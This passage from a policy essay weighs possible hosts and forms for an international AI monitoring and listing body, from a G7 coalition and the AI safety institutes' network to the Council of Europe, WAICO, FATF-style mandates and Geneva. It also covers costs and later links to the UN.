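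That agreement has since become harder to reach. At a closed lunch with heads of government during the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set rules and standards. Amodei wanted it to cover access to frontier models and trade in chips and critical components, without China, according to PYMNTS, which relied on CNBC's source. He also wanted cooperation against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

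Altman instead called for a forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. But Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reported that his colleague Chris Lehane then told reporters the forum would be for "the different democratic countries" and that its standards could help secure their continued access to frontier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that nobody made a binding commitment.

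The case for American leadership is that the strongest models are American, so a coalition without Washington would have little to inspect. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead. The companies also had a commercial reason. Days earlier, Washington had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and an agreed standard might let the companies keep supplying foreign customers. The cutoff also made Europeans at the summit worry about an American "kill switch". Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* noted that Washington opposed multilateral agreements that might weaken its industrial lead.

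A coalition that excludes China would give the United States no insight into Chinese laboratories, and gaining that insight is the best reason it could have to accept inspection itself. PYMNTS compared the idea to a NATO for AI. An alliance is useful for sharing intelligence about attacks, but nobody expects one to publish poor ratings of its leading member.

Carney preferred to compare Altman's forum with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he used to chair. The FSB has 40 secretariat staff and members from 25 jurisdictions, and its regional groups reach 70 more, according to FSB (2025). It works from the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which pays most of its costs, and has been an association under Swiss law since 2013. Like FATF, it is not based on a treaty. China and the United States are both members, so Carney's model would suit a wider group than the one at the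 lunch.

The G20 is a better place than the G7 to start a body that includes both the United States and China, and Britain will chair it in 2027. But G20 leaders also decide by consensus, so one objection from Washington or Beijing would stop the project.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It brings together government bodies that test models and compare methods. Few officials outside these bodies have examined frontier models before release. The network has no legal personality and no permanent staff of its own, and China is not a member.

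The institutes depend on the goodwill of developers and of their own ministers, as Britain learned in September. If the institutes also had to recommend listings, developers might stop cooperating with voluntary tests. The network would be more useful writing test methods and lending experts to a body that someone else runs.

### Strasbourg and Shanghai

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg, has the only binding international treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the Council's secretary general at the time called it "an open treaty with a potentially global reach" (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). Canada and Japan have signed it, as did the United States under President Biden. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database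 (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), but the database's entry for the EU still gives no date for the treaty to take effect. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members.

The Council of Europe's AI convention sets up a conference of the parties, which can discuss how states apply the treaty, make recommendations and consider amendments. Parties must report on their measures within two years of joining, but nobody inspects or grades their compliance. The treaty does not cover national defence. Its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so stolen model weights and escaped AI agents would fall only loosely within its scope.

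A protocol could add a monitoring body, and the Council of Europe has experience running one. Its Moneyval committee is one of FATF's nine regional bodies and evaluates countries using FATF's method. But China has shown no interest in joining a European human rights treaty, and the Senate would have to approve US ratification. The Council of Europe is a fair second choice for a mainly European group that wants a treaty.

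China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

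RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, includes wider cooperation and better access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's stated aims. Xinhua's report on the launch mentions no inspections, grades or lists. Washington would not accept inspectors who worked for an organisation in Shanghai, just as Beijing would not accept the companies' coalition.

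WAICO matters to a designer mainly because it could become a rival. If it issued its own safety certificates, a developer that failed one body's tests could seek approval from the other. Some governments may work with both sides. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the July launch and signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call in September. States like Kazakhstan could carry proposals between the two bodies, which could at least agree on a common form for reporting incidents.

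### A new body launched at a summit

The AI summits have produced declarations but no permanent monitoring institution. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, and the EU signed the first declaration at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. The declaration from the Delhi summit in February 2026 had more endorsers but asked less of them. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reported that 88 countries and organisations endorsed the text, which was built on voluntary measures.

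A group of governments could found a body at the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027. Ministers would sign a mandate like FATF's, and the body would be established under Swiss law. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, is already a foundation under Swiss law, and an agreement with the Swiss government gives it immunities similar to a UN agency's. Immunities granted by Switzerland apply only there, so every other member would have to grant the new body immunities before its inspectors could work in that country.

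A new body can write rules to suit AI and choose its first members, but it has to raise money and build a reputation from scratch, and it may not last. Fourteen governments and the EU launched the Global Partnership on AI as a separate initiative in 2020, and it merged its work with the OECD's in 2024.

### Private and mixed bodies

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, is a non-profit corporation in California. Governments advise it through a committee, but its board makes the decisions. It is funded by fees from the domain-name business. Until October 2016 it worked under a contract with the US government. An AI body on this model could open within a year, hire at market salaries and admit Chinese companies without a treaty.

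ICANN can enforce its contracts because a domain seller that it drops can no longer sell addresses that work everywhere. Nobody can cut off AI developers in a similar way. ICANN is also answerable to American courts and officials. In April 2020 California's attorney general urged it to reject the sale of the company that runs the .org addresses, and ICANN did. A Chinese developer would expect an AI monitoring body modeled on ICANN to face the same pressure in any case that mattered to Washington. Industry fees would also fund that body, so it would depend on the companies it judged.

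The World Anti-Doping Agency is a better private model. It is a Swiss foundation with offices in Montreal, and sports bodies and governments each pay half its budget and share its board. It writes the anti-doping code and publishes the names of organisations that do not comply. Governments cannot sign a private foundation's code, so in 2005 they adopted a UNESCO treaty that commits them to support the code's principles. The agency is still subject to political pressure. The United States withheld $3.6 million in dues for 2024 after a dispute over the agency's handling of positive tests by Chinese swimmers.

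### Which city

FATF requires any government that hosts a meeting to be able to let every member attend. An AI body should ask the same of its permanent host, and this requirement counts against New York. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him. The United States refused visas to Palestinian officials again before the Assembly's 2025 session. Shanghai would raise a similar doubt, because China might refuse visas to delegates from governments it is at odds with.

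Paris hosts FATF's secretariat, but it is also home to Mistral, which the body might have to grade. London has the same problem with Google DeepMind. Vienna has officials who already handle inspectors' visas and immunities for the IAEA. Singapore is on good terms with both great powers, but many members would find it far away. Geneva has diplomats from nearly every state, a flexible host-state law and no frontier developer, so it is probably the best choice, with Vienna close behind. Whichever city is chosen, the host country should have to show that it can protect the building from the kind of attack on the OPCW that the Dutch stopped in 2018.

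### If Washington and Beijing are willing

The two governments are already setting up an AI hotline, according to a Berliner Zeitung headline. If they decided in early 2027 that each wanted to see what the other's laboratories were doing, neither would accept a host that the other dominated, which would rule out the G7, the companies' coalition, the Council of Europe and WAICO. The OECD could host the secretariat but would be awkward for inspectors.

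The quickest way to create the body would be a paragraph in a G20 declaration under Britain's presidency, much as the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force at its Paris summit in 1989. Ministers would then adopt a mandate, and a small secretariat would open in Geneva and review national regulators by invitation. Because the mandate would create no legal obligations, the US Senate would not have to vote on it.

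Inspecting laboratories requires a treaty. Governments could start negotiating a statute now, and if they worked as quickly as the IAEA's founders, they would finish around the end of 2030. American ratification might take much longer. The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the IAEA in June 1998, and the agreement came into force in January 2009.

A treaty that never comes into force can still produce a working body. The United States and China signed the 1996 ban on nuclear tests but have not ratified it, and it is not in force. But its preparatory commission has operated in Vienna since 1997, with more than 300 monitoring stations, and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The AI secretariat could likewise continue under its mandate while parliaments debated ratification. Its immunities in the United States would not require a treaty, because a 1945 law lets the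 president grant them to international organisations in which Congress has authorised American participation.

A formal link with the UN should come with the statute, so that the other 170 or so states have a place to be heard. If Trump or his successor refused to accept the word "UN", the link could wait, as Stubb has more or less conceded.

### If neither will join

A body without both the United States and China would have to start from the group behind the Finnish-Norwegian Call, which Head Topics reported in November included 32 states and the European Commission. Washington and Beijing could each block the body in the G20, and Washington could block it at the OECD. Neither has a veto in the General Assembly, but together they pay about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget and could easily leave a small programme they both disliked short of money.

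The remaining options are a free-standing body in Geneva, founded at the summit in June, or the Council of Europe if the members wanted a treaty. The summit is six months away, so only a short mandate is realistic. The founders would need to agree on the members, the seat, the funding and the date of the first evaluation, but could work out the details of the standard later.

The monitoring body's founders would have some testers to draw on, because five of the ten founding members of the safety institutes' network (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through its Commission) signed the Call at its launch. Britain, whose institute is the most experienced outside the United States, did not. The founders should try hard to recruit Britain.

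The cost is manageable. FATF pays about €132,000 per member of staff. If the AI body had 100 staff, 40 of them technical experts who cost three times as much, the experts would cost €15.9 million a year and the other 60 staff €7.9 million. Travel, rent and other expenses, in proportion to FATF's spending, would add about €4.7 million, for a total of roughly €28.5 million a year. Each of the 33 members would pay less than €0.9 million on average, and the whole budget would be less than half of what Britain spends on its own institute.

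The founders should keep membership open on equal terms from the first day. Otherwise, the US government could reasonably call the body a trade bloc that also runs a laboratory.

### Splitting the work, and moving into the UN later

Different forums could set the standard and list parties. The standard needs wide agreement, because it will apply to every developer and trade law favours standards from bodies that any country can join. Listing must be quick, and the group that does it must be willing to cause offence. So the UN's Dialogue could adopt the five duties of the standard, with advice from the scientific panel, while a smaller body evaluated and listed parties. The safety institutes would write the test methods. Aviation already works partly like this, since ICAO's members agree the standards and the EU decides which airlines to ban.

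Under this split, the people who inspect laboratories would quickly learn which rules are unworkable, but the standard-setters would hear about it late. The 193 members of the UN could also take years to change a threshold that needs revising every year. The Dialogue should therefore adopt only the duties and leave the numbers to the body's technical committee. If the Dialogue has adopted nothing by the time the body is ready to evaluate, the body should begin with its own provisional standard.

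The UN would be a better host for a register of serious incidents than for the listing body. States that would never agree to be graded might still report an escaped agent, and a country with no AI industry needs the warning as much as any other. WAICO's members could use the same register.

The listing body could join the UN system later without giving up its rules. The International Organization for Migration began in 1951 outside the UN, on the initiative of the United States and Belgium, and became a related organisation only in 2016. It kept its own constitution, governing council and budget. An AI body should write the conditions for such a move into its mandate, above all that its voting rules and right to publish reports would not change. The move would make sense once both great powers had joined or 100 states had accepted evaluation.

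FATF kept its listing process outside the UN, but its standard gained wider authority in July 2005, when the Security Council strongly urged all UN members to implement FATF's Recommendations. An AI body could ask the General Assembly for a similar resolution in its first year, because no state has a veto there.
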